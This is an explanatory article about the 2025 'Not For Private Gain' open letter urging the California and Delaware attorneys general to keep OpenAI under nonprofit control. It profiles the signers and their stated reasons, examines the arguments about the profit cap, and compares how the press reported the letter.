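# Who signed the Not For Private Gain letters on OpenAI's restructuring, and why

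## OpenAI's plan and the 37 signatures of April 2025

Not for Private Gain (2025) is an open letter in which 35 people and two organisations asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring. A charity controlled OpenAI's business, and the signatories opposed the company's plan to end that control.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman among its founders. In its early years it had no products or revenue and relied on donations, including about $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024). Its mission, as it later worded it, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

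By 2019 OpenAI's leaders thought that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give. They set up a for-profit company beneath the charity and let investors buy into it. The charity's board governed that company, which is what "nonprofit control" means in this dispute. OpenAI also capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the first round, with everything above the cap going to the charity (OpenAI, 2019).

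On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to replace this structure. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would run and control the business, while the charity would hold shares in it and hire staff for projects in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI presented the change as a way to fund the charity well and give investors the conventional shares they wanted. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) later described the plan more bluntly, as a proposal to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit side.

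Two attorneys general could block the plan, because a charity has no shareholders to sue its directors and states give that job to their attorneys general. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that operates from San Francisco, so it answered to Kathleen Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California. The plan needed approval from both, as Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Jennings had already written to OpenAI in October 2024 that she should review any conversion before it went through, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). In December, one of Bonta's deputies asked OpenAI how it meant to transfer assets out of the charity and reminded it that its articles irrevocably dedicate those assets to a charitable purpose, as The Markup (2025) reported.

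### What the signers asked for

The organisers sent the 28-page letter to the two attorneys general on 17 April 2025 and published it on 23 April. The journalist Garrison Lovely obtained a copy and wrote about it in his newsletter, Obsolete, under the headline *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*.

One of the signers' two requests was that the attorneys general demand answers from OpenAI to thirteen questions listed in the letter. Several concern what alternatives the board had considered, how much pressure investors had applied, and whether any director stood to receive equity in the new company. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its long-term mission, and the signers asked what had changed by September 2024 to turn those safeguards into obstacles. They also asked who would own AGI if OpenAI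 built it, and whether Microsoft, a key investor, would have the same rights to it as to OpenAI's current systems.

The other request was to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. To the signers, this meant that OpenAI's leaders should have a legal duty, enforceable by the attorneys general, to put the mission ahead of profit and ahead of winning the race to AGI. They also wanted the profit cap to stay and AGI itself to belong to the nonprofit or a similar body. Finally, they wanted OpenAI to keep the promise in its Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

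The signers accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests to meet a release date and of going back on a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to the team responsible for AGI's safety. These alleged failures happened while the charity was in charge, so a sceptic could conclude that nonprofit control had achieved little. The signers replied in a footnote that a legal commitment gives the authorities something to enforce, and that the remedy for a breach is to enforce the commitment, not to abolish it. That answer is reasonable, but it depends heavily on two state offices being willing to act.

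This is also why they asked for more than a halt to the restructuring. They wanted most board members to have no personal interest in the for-profit company, and they wanted the board to have its own staff and budget and to get prompt information from management. They also wanted the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring. They suggested that the attorneys general oversee these changes themselves or appoint an independent body to do so.

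Earlier the same month, a different coalition, made up of more than 50 California nonprofit leaders, had petitioned Bonta. Its main concern was that the charity receive full value for anything it gave up. The signers of the April letter went further, arguing that the charity should not sell its control at any price, because no amount of money could buy it comparable influence over how AGI develops. They asked the reader to imagine a nonprofit devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

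Despite its title, the letter concedes in a first-page footnote that a commercial company could, in principle, build AGI responsibly. Its complaint was specific to OpenAI, which had promised to hold itself to a higher standard, had benefited repeatedly from its charitable status, and now wanted to drop that status under the kind of pressure it was meant to withstand. This narrower complaint probably made the letter easier to sign for people who did not object to commercial AI itself. One signer, Margaret Mitchell, worked for the AI company Hugging Face.

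### The 37 names

The PDF edition of Not For Private Gain (2025) lists the signatures in six blocks on its last page. The blocks have no headings, so the group names below are descriptions. The affiliations and dates come from the letter, with a few affiliations shortened.

| Group | Number | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting side | 4 | Page Hedley (OpenAI 2017–2018); Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin (Encode AI); Tyler Whitmer (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) |
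| Scholars of law, economics and business | 11 | Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig (Harvard Law School); Oliver Hart (Harvard University, Nobel laureate); Anu Bradford and Katharina Pistor (Columbia Law School); Joseph Stiglitz (Columbia University, Nobel laureate); Samuel Brunson (Loyola University Chicago School of Law); Michael Dorff (UCLA School of Law); Marc Rotenberg (Georgetown Law); Kevin Werbach (The Wharton School, University of Pennsylvania); Luigi Zingales (University of Chicago) |
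| AI researchers | 3 | Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley); Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto, Nobel laureate); Margaret Mitchell (Hugging Face) |
| Further former OpenAI employees | 9 | Scott Aaronson (2022–2024); Steven Adler (2020–2024); Jacob Hilton (2018–2023); Daniel Kokotajlo (2022–2024); Ryan Lowe (2019–2024); Gretchen Krueger (2019–2024); Girish Sastry (2019–2024); Nisan Stiennon (2018–2020); Anish Tondwalkar (2023–2024) |
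| Organisations | 2 | Center for Humane Technology; The Tech Oversight Project |
| Other advocates and experts | 8 | Jason Green-Lowe (Center for AI Policy); Christabel Randolph (Center for AI and Digital Policy); Ed Howard (Children's Advocacy Institute, University of San Diego); Sam Hiner (Young People's Alliance); Joan F. Neal (NETWORK, a Catholic social justice lobby); Reed Schuler (MIT); Jennifer Gibson (Psst.org); Arturo Béjar (at Facebook 2009–2015) |

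### The drafters

Hedley, Gandhi and Whitmer wrote most of the letter, according to Obsolete. Lovely, who writes Obsolete, disclosed some ties to the people and groups involved. Encode AI receives money from the Omidyar Network, where he was a reporter in residence, and in 2022 he did media consulting for Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley had until recently held an AI policy job. These ties make him a well-informed source on who wrote the letter, though not a detached judge of it.

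Hedley, a lawyer, was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, when the nonprofit was still working out how best to handle the technology it hoped to build, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday. He left before the for-profit arm existed, so his first-hand knowledge was of the charity before it had investors to answer to.

Whitmer founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and is its president. Gandhi was political director of Encode AI, an advocacy group. Calvin was also from Encode and signed in the same block, though Lovely does not name him among the main authors. Encode had made much the same case to a judge four months before the April letter, in a brief offered in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Encode (2024) argued that the charity and its board had made binding commitments to the public, that removing nonprofit control would undermine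 them, and that an injunction against the conversion was therefore in the public interest. The April letter made that argument outside Musk's case, to officials who could act on their own authority.

### The scholars

Seven of the eleven scholars were at law schools, and six of the eleven were at Harvard or Columbia. Some of their fields are more relevant to the question than others.

Dorff's work comes closest to the plan itself, since he wrote a book, *Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation*, about the kind of company that OpenAI wanted to become. Much of the book is a guide for founders and directors who want to use this form well. But Dorff regards the statutes behind these companies as good at reinforcing a social mission and poor at enforcing one. According to a notice for the book in Southwestern Law School's *Southwestern Law Review Presents*, he worries that existing enforcement is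 too weak to prevent "purpose washing".

Similarly, the signers argued in the letter that at a public benefit corporation (PBC), only shareholders could go to court over the balance between profit and public benefit, and that shareholders have strong financial reasons to tip that balance towards profit. Under the existing structure, the attorneys general could go to court on the public's behalf. Because the letter opposed turning OpenAI into a PBC, a signature from someone who likes PBCs is more informative than one from someone who objects to all of them.

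Brunson works on federal income tax and nonprofit organisations. His faculty page, Loyola University Chicago's *Samuel D. Brunson*, mentions research on how the income tax both regulates tax-exempt organisations and fails to regulate them. The letter relies on state charity law and hardly touches tax, but it deals with a similar problem, which is how to make a tax-exempt organisation stick to the purpose that earned it the exemption.

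Bebchuk studies corporate governance, which covers who controls companies and whom their managers answer to. Hart won the economics Nobel in 2016 for his work on contract theory. Part of that theory concerns who should have the right to decide in situations a contract leaves open, since no contract can foresee them all. That is a central question in the dispute. OpenAI proposed to exchange the charity's economic interest in the business for shares in the PBC. The signers replied that this was payment for something the charity already owned, and that the plan put no dollar value on the right to decide. That right could easily prove more valuable than the economic interest, because the technology does not yet exist and nobody can list its uses in advance.

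Of the other economists, Stiglitz is a former chief economist of the World Bank, and Zingales teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. Less than two weeks before the letter appeared, Lessig had filed an amicus brief, a court submission from people who are not parties to the case, for twelve former OpenAI employees in Musk's case. Bradford, Pistor, Rotenberg and Werbach signed with only their affiliations. The first three were at law schools, and Werbach was at Wharton, a business school.

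### The AI researchers

Hinton, Mitchell and Russell, the smallest group of individual signatories, are experts in AI rather than law. Their expertise bears on the legal argument's premise that AGI might be powerful and dangerous enough for control of it to matter more than money.

Hinton did pioneering work on deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. He resigned from Google in May 2023 so he could warn freely that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. The drafters used the fact that Altman and senior OpenAI employees had, like Hinton, signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Russell is a professor of computer science at Berkeley. Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, according to Goldman.

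### The former employees

Ten former OpenAI employees signed, including Hedley. At least one of them worked there in every year from 2017 to 2024, and seven left in 2024, the year OpenAI announced its plan.

The letter gives their dates at OpenAI but not their jobs, and press accounts describe only some of those jobs. Stiennon was an AI engineer and Tondwalkar a software engineer on the technical staff, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday. Goldman calls Stiennon, Tondwalkar, Aaronson and Lowe researchers. Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry were among the twelve people behind the amicus brief. Fortune (2025) reported that most of that group had held titles in policy or in AI safety and alignment research (alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). This does not establish what any one of the five did, but it suggests that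 the signers came more from the parts of OpenAI concerned with risk than from those that sold products.

These people could know things a law professor could not, partly because they had probably agreed to the old structure themselves. When OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019, it said that every investor and employee signed an agreement putting the Charter first, even at the expense of their own financial stake. The paperwork opened with a large purple box stating this. All nine employees listed after Hedley were at OpenAI in 2019 or later.

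Six of them (Aaronson, Adler, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Lowe and Sastry) were also at OpenAI throughout 2023, when Altman praised the structure to Congress and the nonprofit's board briefly removed him as chief executive. They saw the nonprofit use its control, and they saw how quickly the board's decision was reversed.

The thirteen questions give a fair idea of what the signers did not know, including what analysis the board had done, which directors had taken part in the decision, and whether the profit cap would survive. In places they had to rely on press reports. The former employees could speak about OpenAI's promises to its staff and its conduct up to 2024, but they, like the other signers, seem to have had no inside knowledge of the reasoning behind the restructuring.

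### The organisations and the other advocates

Only two organisations signed the letter, the Center for Humane Technology and The Tech Oversight Project. Everyone else signed as an individual and listed an affiliation, which does not mean that their employer endorsed the letter. For example, two people from Encode AI signed, but the organisation did not.

The last eight signers have the most varied backgrounds. Béjar led Facebook's Protect and Care team from 2009 to 2015, so he had seen from the inside how a large commercial platform handles user safety. Green-Lowe and Randolph came from groups that work on AI policy, Hiner and Howard from organisations for young people and children, Neal from a Catholic lobby for social justice, Gibson from Psst.org and Schuler from MIT. Most of these affiliations have no obvious connection with corporate law or building AI systems. They make more sense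 given that the signers claimed to speak for the public, which they argued is the legal beneficiary of OpenAI's charity.

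## Why they signed, in their own words

Some people who signed the April letter had spoken out about AI companies before. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter asking the companies to let staff speak about risks. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees. Seven gave their names, and two of those, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, later signed the April letter. The six anonymous signers were all from OpenAI, and some of them may also have signed the April letter. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio endorsed the 2024 letter.

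The employees asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and to allow open criticism. They also asked companies to protect staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. OpenAI had recently been in trouble over the agreements it asked departing employees to sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, Altman had to abandon a policy that threatened to take back stock grants from people who did not cooperate. In response to the letter, OpenAI defended its safety record and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee.

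The 2024 letter's signers wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to change this. OpenAI's nonprofit control was such a structure, yet ten months later Hilton and Kokotajlo signed the April letter asking two states to preserve it. The two positions are compatible, because a safeguard can be inadequate and still worth keeping. But their April signatures don't show confidence that a charity's board could keep OpenAI safe on its own.

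### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

On 11 April 2025, six days before the organisers sent the April letter, Lawrence Lessig asked a federal court in California to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees. They had worked at the company at various times between 2018 and 2024. They argued that the nonprofit would fundamentally violate its mission if it agreed to give up its controlling role, according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*.

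Much of their case was about recruitment. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reported the twelve's claim that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to attract staff, especially people worried about AI safety, and that some recruits had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because they trusted this oversight. If so, OpenAI had benefited from its promise, and those recruits could not undo their choice when the company changed its plans. Lessig wrote in the brief that the conversion would breach the trust of employees and donors who had relied on OpenAI's commitments.

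The harshest account came from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Markov, in a declaration filed with the brief, called the Charter a "smoke screen" that drew in idealistic people while placing no real check on OpenAI's growth. Markov reached this view through the dispute over exit agreements, which Altman had denied knowing about before documents bearing his signature came to light. Markov concluded that Altman had lied to staff and was probably insincere about the Charter too. The claim about the Charter is a guess about Altman's motives, and the documents do not prove it.

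Markov worked for a competitor, so his declaration warrants some caution. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He signed only the brief, so his declaration does not explain why others signed the April letter.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief in a footnote to an order on whether to dismiss claims in the case. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, compares this with the court's earlier acceptance of Encode's brief. One commenter argued that the employees had mostly offered facts about meetings, memos and promises, which outsiders to a case cannot introduce through a brief. Another pointed out that at this stage a court asks only whether the claims would hold up if the accusations were true, without weighing evidence. These are readers'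 opinions about a short footnote, but on either explanation the refusal has no bearing on whether the employees' account was accurate.

Five of the twelve were also among the ten former employees on the April letter, so 17 people signed at least one of the two documents.

| Document signed | Number | Former OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and April letter | 5 | Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Girish Sastry |
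| Brief only | 7 | Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Jeffrey Wu |
| April letter only | 5 | Scott Aaronson, Page Hedley, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon, Anish Tondwalkar |

Only Hilton and Kokotajlo signed the brief as well as the April letter and the 2024 letter. Former employees outside the 17 also objected in public. The Decoder quotes Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, as saying that the plan was not what he had signed up for. Miles Brundage, who had led policy work at the company, warned that the nonprofit was gradually losing control.

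### An effort without Musk

The brief supported Musk's side of a lawsuit. Hedley told the Associated Press that some signers of the April letter backed the suit while others were "understandably cynical", because Musk runs a competing AI company. Markov had written on X that the brief was entirely about the public interest and had nothing to do with Musk.

In a statement released with the April letter, Hinton said he liked OpenAI's mission and wanted the company to carry it out "instead of enriching their investors". He added that he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission that did not involve Musk. He did not mention the risk of human extinction, though he has warned about it publicly.

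Writing to the attorneys general therefore had a practical advantage over joining the lawsuit, because people who had just supported Musk's case in court could sign the same letter as people who wanted nothing to do with the case.

### Promises and safety

Several signers released statements like Hinton's to the press. These statements are meant to persuade, so the signers may have had other reasons that they did not make public. The statements differ quite a lot in emphasis.

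Hilton objected that OpenAI's leaders were proposing to abandon a promise. In a statement quoted by NBC DFW, the website of a Dallas television station, he said they had repeatedly told staff that the company's primary duty was to humanity. He said they had described this as a legally binding promise, written into the Charter and enforced through the company's structure. Hilton was at OpenAI both before and after it created its for-profit arm. His complaint is close to the argument about recruitment in the brief, which he had also signed.

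Stiennon was mainly concerned about the technology itself. Stiennon said OpenAI might one day build something "that could get us all killed", and credited the company for being controlled by a nonprofit with a duty to humanity. Stiennon thought that duty ruled out the nonprofit giving up control.

A duty to humanity rules out giving up control only if the nonprofit could not serve humanity better with whatever it received in return. The argument leaves out this step, but the April letter's claim that the charity's control is beyond price supplies it. As a possible exception, Lovely suggested in Obsolete that a truly independent organisation with $150 billion, devoted to lobbying for binding safeguards on AI, might do more for the mission than control of a single company that others could overtake. OpenAI had not proposed anything like that, and Lovely conceded that his alternative might sound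 far-fetched. Still, his example shows that the claim about price depends on how the money would be used.

Hedley explained his reasons at greater length in an interview with the Associated Press. He was ultimately worried about who would own and control the technology once it existed. He said that after the success of ChatGPT, he had watched OpenAI increasingly cut corners on safety testing and rush out products to stay ahead of competitors. He expected the consequences of such decisions to get worse as the technology became more powerful. He thought the incentives to rush would grow under the proposed structure, and nobody would be left who could tell the company to stop.

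Hedley left in 2018, so he probably knew little more about the ChatGPT years than someone who followed the press closely. But his prediction about incentives does not require inside knowledge, because it is based on how the two structures work.

Anish Tondwalkar was most concerned about the Charter's promise to stand aside for a safety-conscious project that is closer to AGI. Tondwalkar said that this safeguard and OpenAI's duty to the public could "vanish overnight" if the company became a for-profit. The former employees had explained in the brief that keeping the promise would mean standing down just when OpenAI had the most to gain. A charity's board could do that, because it has no duty to make money. Shareholders would lose heavily if the company stood down, so they would have reason to push it to race ahead, even if that meant cutting corners on safety. OpenAI could repeat the promise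 in its new form, but outsiders would have less reason to believe it.

Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, noted that OpenAI had backed away from its promise of computing power for safety research while a nonprofit still nominally oversaw the company. He found it "terrifying" to imagine how OpenAI would behave once it was free to concentrate on profit.

### The duty to the public

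Michael Dorff, a law professor, and Tyler Whitmer, one of the letter's main drafters, set out their reasons in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (2025). They begin by granting that experts disagree about what AGI means, whether anyone will ever achieve it, and whether anyone should try, which is a very different starting point from Stiennon's. As the title suggests, their concern is that OpenAI should answer to the public for its charitable purpose, and a charity owes that whether or not its technology turns out to be dangerous. They published the article in June 2025, after OpenAI had revised its plan, so it is good evidence of their general view but less direct evidence of what they were thinking in April.

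Markov made a related point about what the public would lose. Wilkins quotes him in *Former OpenAI Staffers Implore Courts to Block What It's Trying to Do* as saying that directors of a PBC would be allowed, but not required, to balance the mission against shareholders' interests. This is imprecise, because directors of a PBC do have to balance the two. He also said the public would have no recourse if it disliked the balance they struck, which the signers of the April letter also believed.

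In a one-sentence statement, Oliver Hart called the proposed change in governance "dangerous" and said that people should resist it. He did not say what the danger was, but he may have had in mind what he and Luigi Zingales, who also signed, call "amoral drift" in their earlier work, the way market pressures gradually wear down a company's social mission. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies the idea to OpenAI. It treats Altman's return in 2023, after pressure from Microsoft and from staff whom OpenAI could not replace, as a sign that the company may already have drifted a long way.

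On this theory, removing the charity's control would remove an obstacle to further drift. The same episode is also evidence that the obstacle was weak. Hart may well have thought both, but his one sentence isn't enough to tell.

### Zingales and the profit cap

Zingales gave the most specific argument of any signer. In his statement in Obsolete, he said that the cap of 100 times the capital invested did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise money. He concluded that the purpose of transferring control to a for-profit was to overrule the requirement to use AI for the benefit of humanity.

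Some arithmetic shows why he thought the cap was harmless. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into OpenAI at its March 2025 valuation of $300 billion. The cap lets the investor collect up to $1 billion. Ignoring payouts and new shares, OpenAI would have to be worth $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States, before the cap cost the investor anything. Reaching that value in ten years would take a return of about 58% a year, so few investors would turn down the deal because of the cap.

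The exception would be an investor who took Altman's more extravagant predictions seriously. In 2020 he said that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that civilisation could ever reach. The cap was meant to keep most of the profit from going to investors if that happened.

The figure of 100 also came from the first round of investment. OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds, and neither Zingales's statement nor the April letter gives later investors' caps. With a hypothetical cap of ten times, the same investor would hit the limit at a valuation of $3 trillion, which a few listed companies have already reached. A tenfold return over ten years is about 26% a year. A venture investor could reasonably hope for more, so a cap of this size might well make it harder to raise money.

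OpenAI's own account also contradicts Zingales. In a court filing of 9 April 2025, quoted in Not for Private Gain, the company said that its structure made it harder to attract investment and to hire and keep skilled people, because its competitors could offer ordinary shares. It added that recent investors had insisted on the right to withdraw from some commitments, or get their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk and had good reason to stress these difficulties. But the signers of the April letter themselves cited reports that recent investors had made their funding conditional on removing the cap, which investors would hardly have done if they thought the cap irrelevant.

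On the other hand, OpenAI had just completed the largest private tech funding round ever, worth $40 billion. According to NBC DFW, investors could cut this to as little as $30 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Obsolete reported a greater risk, that investors could ask for the return of most of the more than $46 billion OpenAI had raised since October 2024. If only $10 billion was at risk, Zingales was exaggerating only somewhat. If most of the $46 billion was at risk, OpenAI had raised the money largely on the expectation that it would drop the old structure, and the size of the round does little to support him.

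The other half of his argument is stronger. Complaints about the cap would explain changing the cap, but OpenAI could have done that while leaving the charity in charge. The signers made this objection in the April letter, noting that OpenAI had never explained why simpler shares required an end to nonprofit control. OpenAI came closer to explaining this in May, in a letter to Bonta titled *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It conceded that nonprofit oversight itself had deterred investors, according to a summary of *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, an article about the letter.

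This makes Zingales wrong about fundraising and partly right about motive. If oversight deterred investors, the structure did limit what OpenAI could raise. But it deterred them because the board had to place the mission ahead of their returns, which is the requirement he accused OpenAI of wanting to escape. His word "overrule" still goes too far, because OpenAI said it would keep the mission and weigh investors' interests alongside it.

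The cap also affected who would get rich from AGI. In the April letter, the signers warned that removing it might shift an enormous amount of wealth from humanity at large to shareholders. Among the individual statements, only Hinton's remark about enriching investors comes close to this concern, and no signer gave it as their main reason. Not for Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) notes that the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025 removed the cap.

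### The signers without a statement

Eight of the 35 people who signed the April letter gave their own reasons in reports by Obsolete, the Associated Press, NBC DFW and Goldman: Green-Lowe, Hart, Hedley, Hilton, Hinton, Stiennon, Tondwalkar and Zingales. Half of them are former OpenAI employees. Dorff and Whitmer gave their reasons later.

The four reports contain no personal explanation from Aaronson, Adler, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Lessig, Lowe, Mitchell, Russell, Sastry, Stiglitz or Werbach. They also have none from the scholars Bebchuk, Bradford, Brunson, Pistor and Rotenberg, the drafters Gandhi and Calvin, or any of the advocates and outside experts except Green-Lowe. Any of them may have given reasons elsewhere. They all endorsed the arguments in the letter, but that doesn't show which argument persuaded them. For example, Stiglitz has written about inequality and Russell about the risk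 of losing control of AI, but the reports don't include a statement from either man that this was why he signed.

The amicus brief is the next best evidence for four of these people. Adler, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry all put their names to its account of OpenAI's promises to staff, so they probably shared Hilton's sense of a broken commitment. Lessig's reasons are less clear, because he wrote the brief as the twelve employees' lawyer. Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, later published an essay in the *New York Times* that questioned the company's commitment to reducing its chatbot's mental health risks, according to Common Dreams. The essay shows that Adler was worried about safety at OpenAI, but it was about the company's products and does not explain why Adler signed in April.

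## How the press reported the names and how OpenAI replied

Most reporters who covered the April letter led with the former OpenAI employees. The Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025) began with them and introduced the Nobel laureates as their backers. Because other outlets carry AP stories, many readers probably saw the letter described this way.

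Other journalists described the signatories differently. Booth's TIME article, *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In*, referred to "dozens of prominent figures". The Decoder's *AI pioneers warn OpenAI's corporate overhaul could betray its original mission* put the three AI researchers first. Jones's Semafor report, *Law experts, former employees push to stop OpenAI's nonprofit structure change* (2025), put the lawyers first. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025) has the least reliable account of who signed.

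The table compares these five reports with those in Fortune and Obsolete. The last column covers only signers quoted individually, not quotations from the letter.

| Report | Headline | First people named as signers | Former employees | Signers quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Former employees | Hedley | 10 | Hedley, Hinton, Stiennon, Tondwalkar |
| Goldman (Fortune) | Former employees | Hinton, Mitchell, Russell | 9 | None |
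| Booth (TIME) | Experts | Hinton, Lessig | "Several" | Gandhi, Russell |
| The Decoder | AI pioneers | Hinton, Mitchell, Russell | No count | None |
| SiliconANGLE | Former staff and AI experts | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | 7, plus 4 current staff | Hinton |
| Obsolete | Former employees and Nobel laureates | Hinton, Stiglitz | No count | Hart, Hinton, Stiennon, Zingales |
| Jones (Semafor) | Law experts and former employees | Hedley | No count | Hedley |

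Six of the seven reports name Hinton, and five name Russell. No other signer is named in more than three. As a group, the former employees got the most attention, and five of the seven headlines mention them.

The law professors got the least attention. Lessig is the only one named in any of the seven reports. Bebchuk, Bradford, Brunson, Dorff, Pistor, Rotenberg and Werbach appear in none of them, although most of the letter is about charity and company law. Someone who read only the news could easily have thought the letter was a warning from AI experts that some lawyers had also signed.

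In Booth's article, Russell explained his objection by comparing the nonprofit's power over the company to an "off-switch" that OpenAI was proposing to disable. Gandhi, one of the drafters, answered the argument that OpenAI's competitors were all for-profit companies. He said this was like asking why a conservation charity can't become a logging company when other logging companies exist. Including these two, at least ten of the 35 people had given the press their own reasons by the end of April.

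Russell's comparison describes the nonprofit's legal power well, but it probably overstates the control the nonprofit exercised in practice. The closest the board had come to using the switch was in 2023, when it briefly removed Altman.

Hedley made a more lawyerly case to Jones than to the Associated Press. He said OpenAI could fix inefficiencies in its structure, but if investors disliked the mission coming first, "that's too bad". When Jones observed that OpenAI already worked much like a commercial company, Hedley replied that behaviour inconsistent with the law has to change.

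Of the seven reports, only Lovely's in Obsolete discloses its author's ties to people behind the letter. Lovely was also the most openly sympathetic of the reporters, writing that the letter "surgically dissects" OpenAI's justifications. OpenAI did not answer his request for comment, so his article presents the company's side mostly through quotations that the letter's drafters chose.

### Nine former employees or ten

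The Associated Press correctly counted ten former employees, while Goldman counted nine, leaving out Hedley. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) lists him first among the signatures, next to the other drafters, with "OpenAI 2017-2018" under his name. The other nine are listed together much further down, after the professors and the AI researchers. Goldman names exactly those nine, so Fortune most likely counted only that group. The Associated Press had interviewed Hedley, so it was unlikely to miss him.

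### Names from another letter

SiliconANGLE made more serious errors. It reported that the signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, along with eleven current and former OpenAI employees, four of them current employees who stayed anonymous. The signed list includes none of the three researchers, no anonymous signers and no current OpenAI employees.

These details all match *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of June 2024. Kumar and Nanda signed that letter and Bengio endorsed it. Its OpenAI signers were five named former employees, two anonymous former employees and four anonymous current ones, which also makes eleven. Hinton and Russell are connected with both letters, which may explain the mix-up.

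SiliconANGLE also presented quotations from a 2024 letter as if they came from the April letter. One was the phrase about companies' "strong financial incentives", which MacRumors' *OpenAI Employees Warn of Advanced AI Dangers* (2024) had quoted ten months before the April letter existed. Another expressed doubts about "bespoke structures of corporate governance", which made the April signers appear to dismiss the kind of safeguard they were defending.

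The claim about anonymous employees also matters, because signatures from four people then working at OpenAI would have been evidence of a revolt inside the company and a much bigger story. Nothing in the list supports the claim. The errors are harder to spot because other parts of the report, including Hinton's remark about Musk and a 2017 quotation from Altman, do belong to the April campaign.

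### Beside Musk or apart from him

Nearly every report mentioned Musk's lawsuit, but reporters differed on how the signers related to it. Jones opened by saying that Musk "isn't the only one fighting" to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, which accurately separates the two efforts. Konnath (2025) merged them in a headline for the legal news service Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Workers, Nobel Laureates Back Musk OpenAI Fight*.

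That headline would have fit the former employees' amicus brief, and it was accurate about the five people who signed both the brief and the April letter, but it was misleading about the laureates. Hinton had just said he was glad about an effort that did not involve Musk, and neither Hart nor Stiglitz endorsed the lawsuit in any of these reports.

Wilkins mixed the two groups differently in an article for Futurism. The headline describes former staff as imploring the courts, although the signers had written to two attorneys general. The article quotes Todor Markov at length without mentioning that he had signed only the brief.

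The signers' independence from Musk was news partly because his lawsuit had been going badly. In March a federal judge had refused his request to block the restructuring while the case went on. Booth explained that the decision depended largely on whether Musk had legal standing to bring his claim. Standing was not a problem for the attorneys general. The judge thought Musk's argument about OpenAI's charitable purpose deserved a hearing and moved the trial up to the autumn.

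Musk had also asked Bonta for "relator status", which would have let him sue in California's name. According to Obsolete, Bonta's office turned him down the week the organisers sent their letter, noting his personal and financial interests through his company xAI. Lovely added that Bonta and Jennings are both elected Democrats and that Musk had become toxic to their party. An attorney general who acted at Hinton's request would not seem to be doing Musk a favour.

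The signers were harder for OpenAI to dismiss than Musk was. OpenAI had countersued him earlier in April, accusing him of using bad-faith tactics to slow it down for his own benefit. That accusation was plausible against the owner of a rival company, but not against signers such as a retired Google researcher or a professor of tax law.

### The remark about Anthropic

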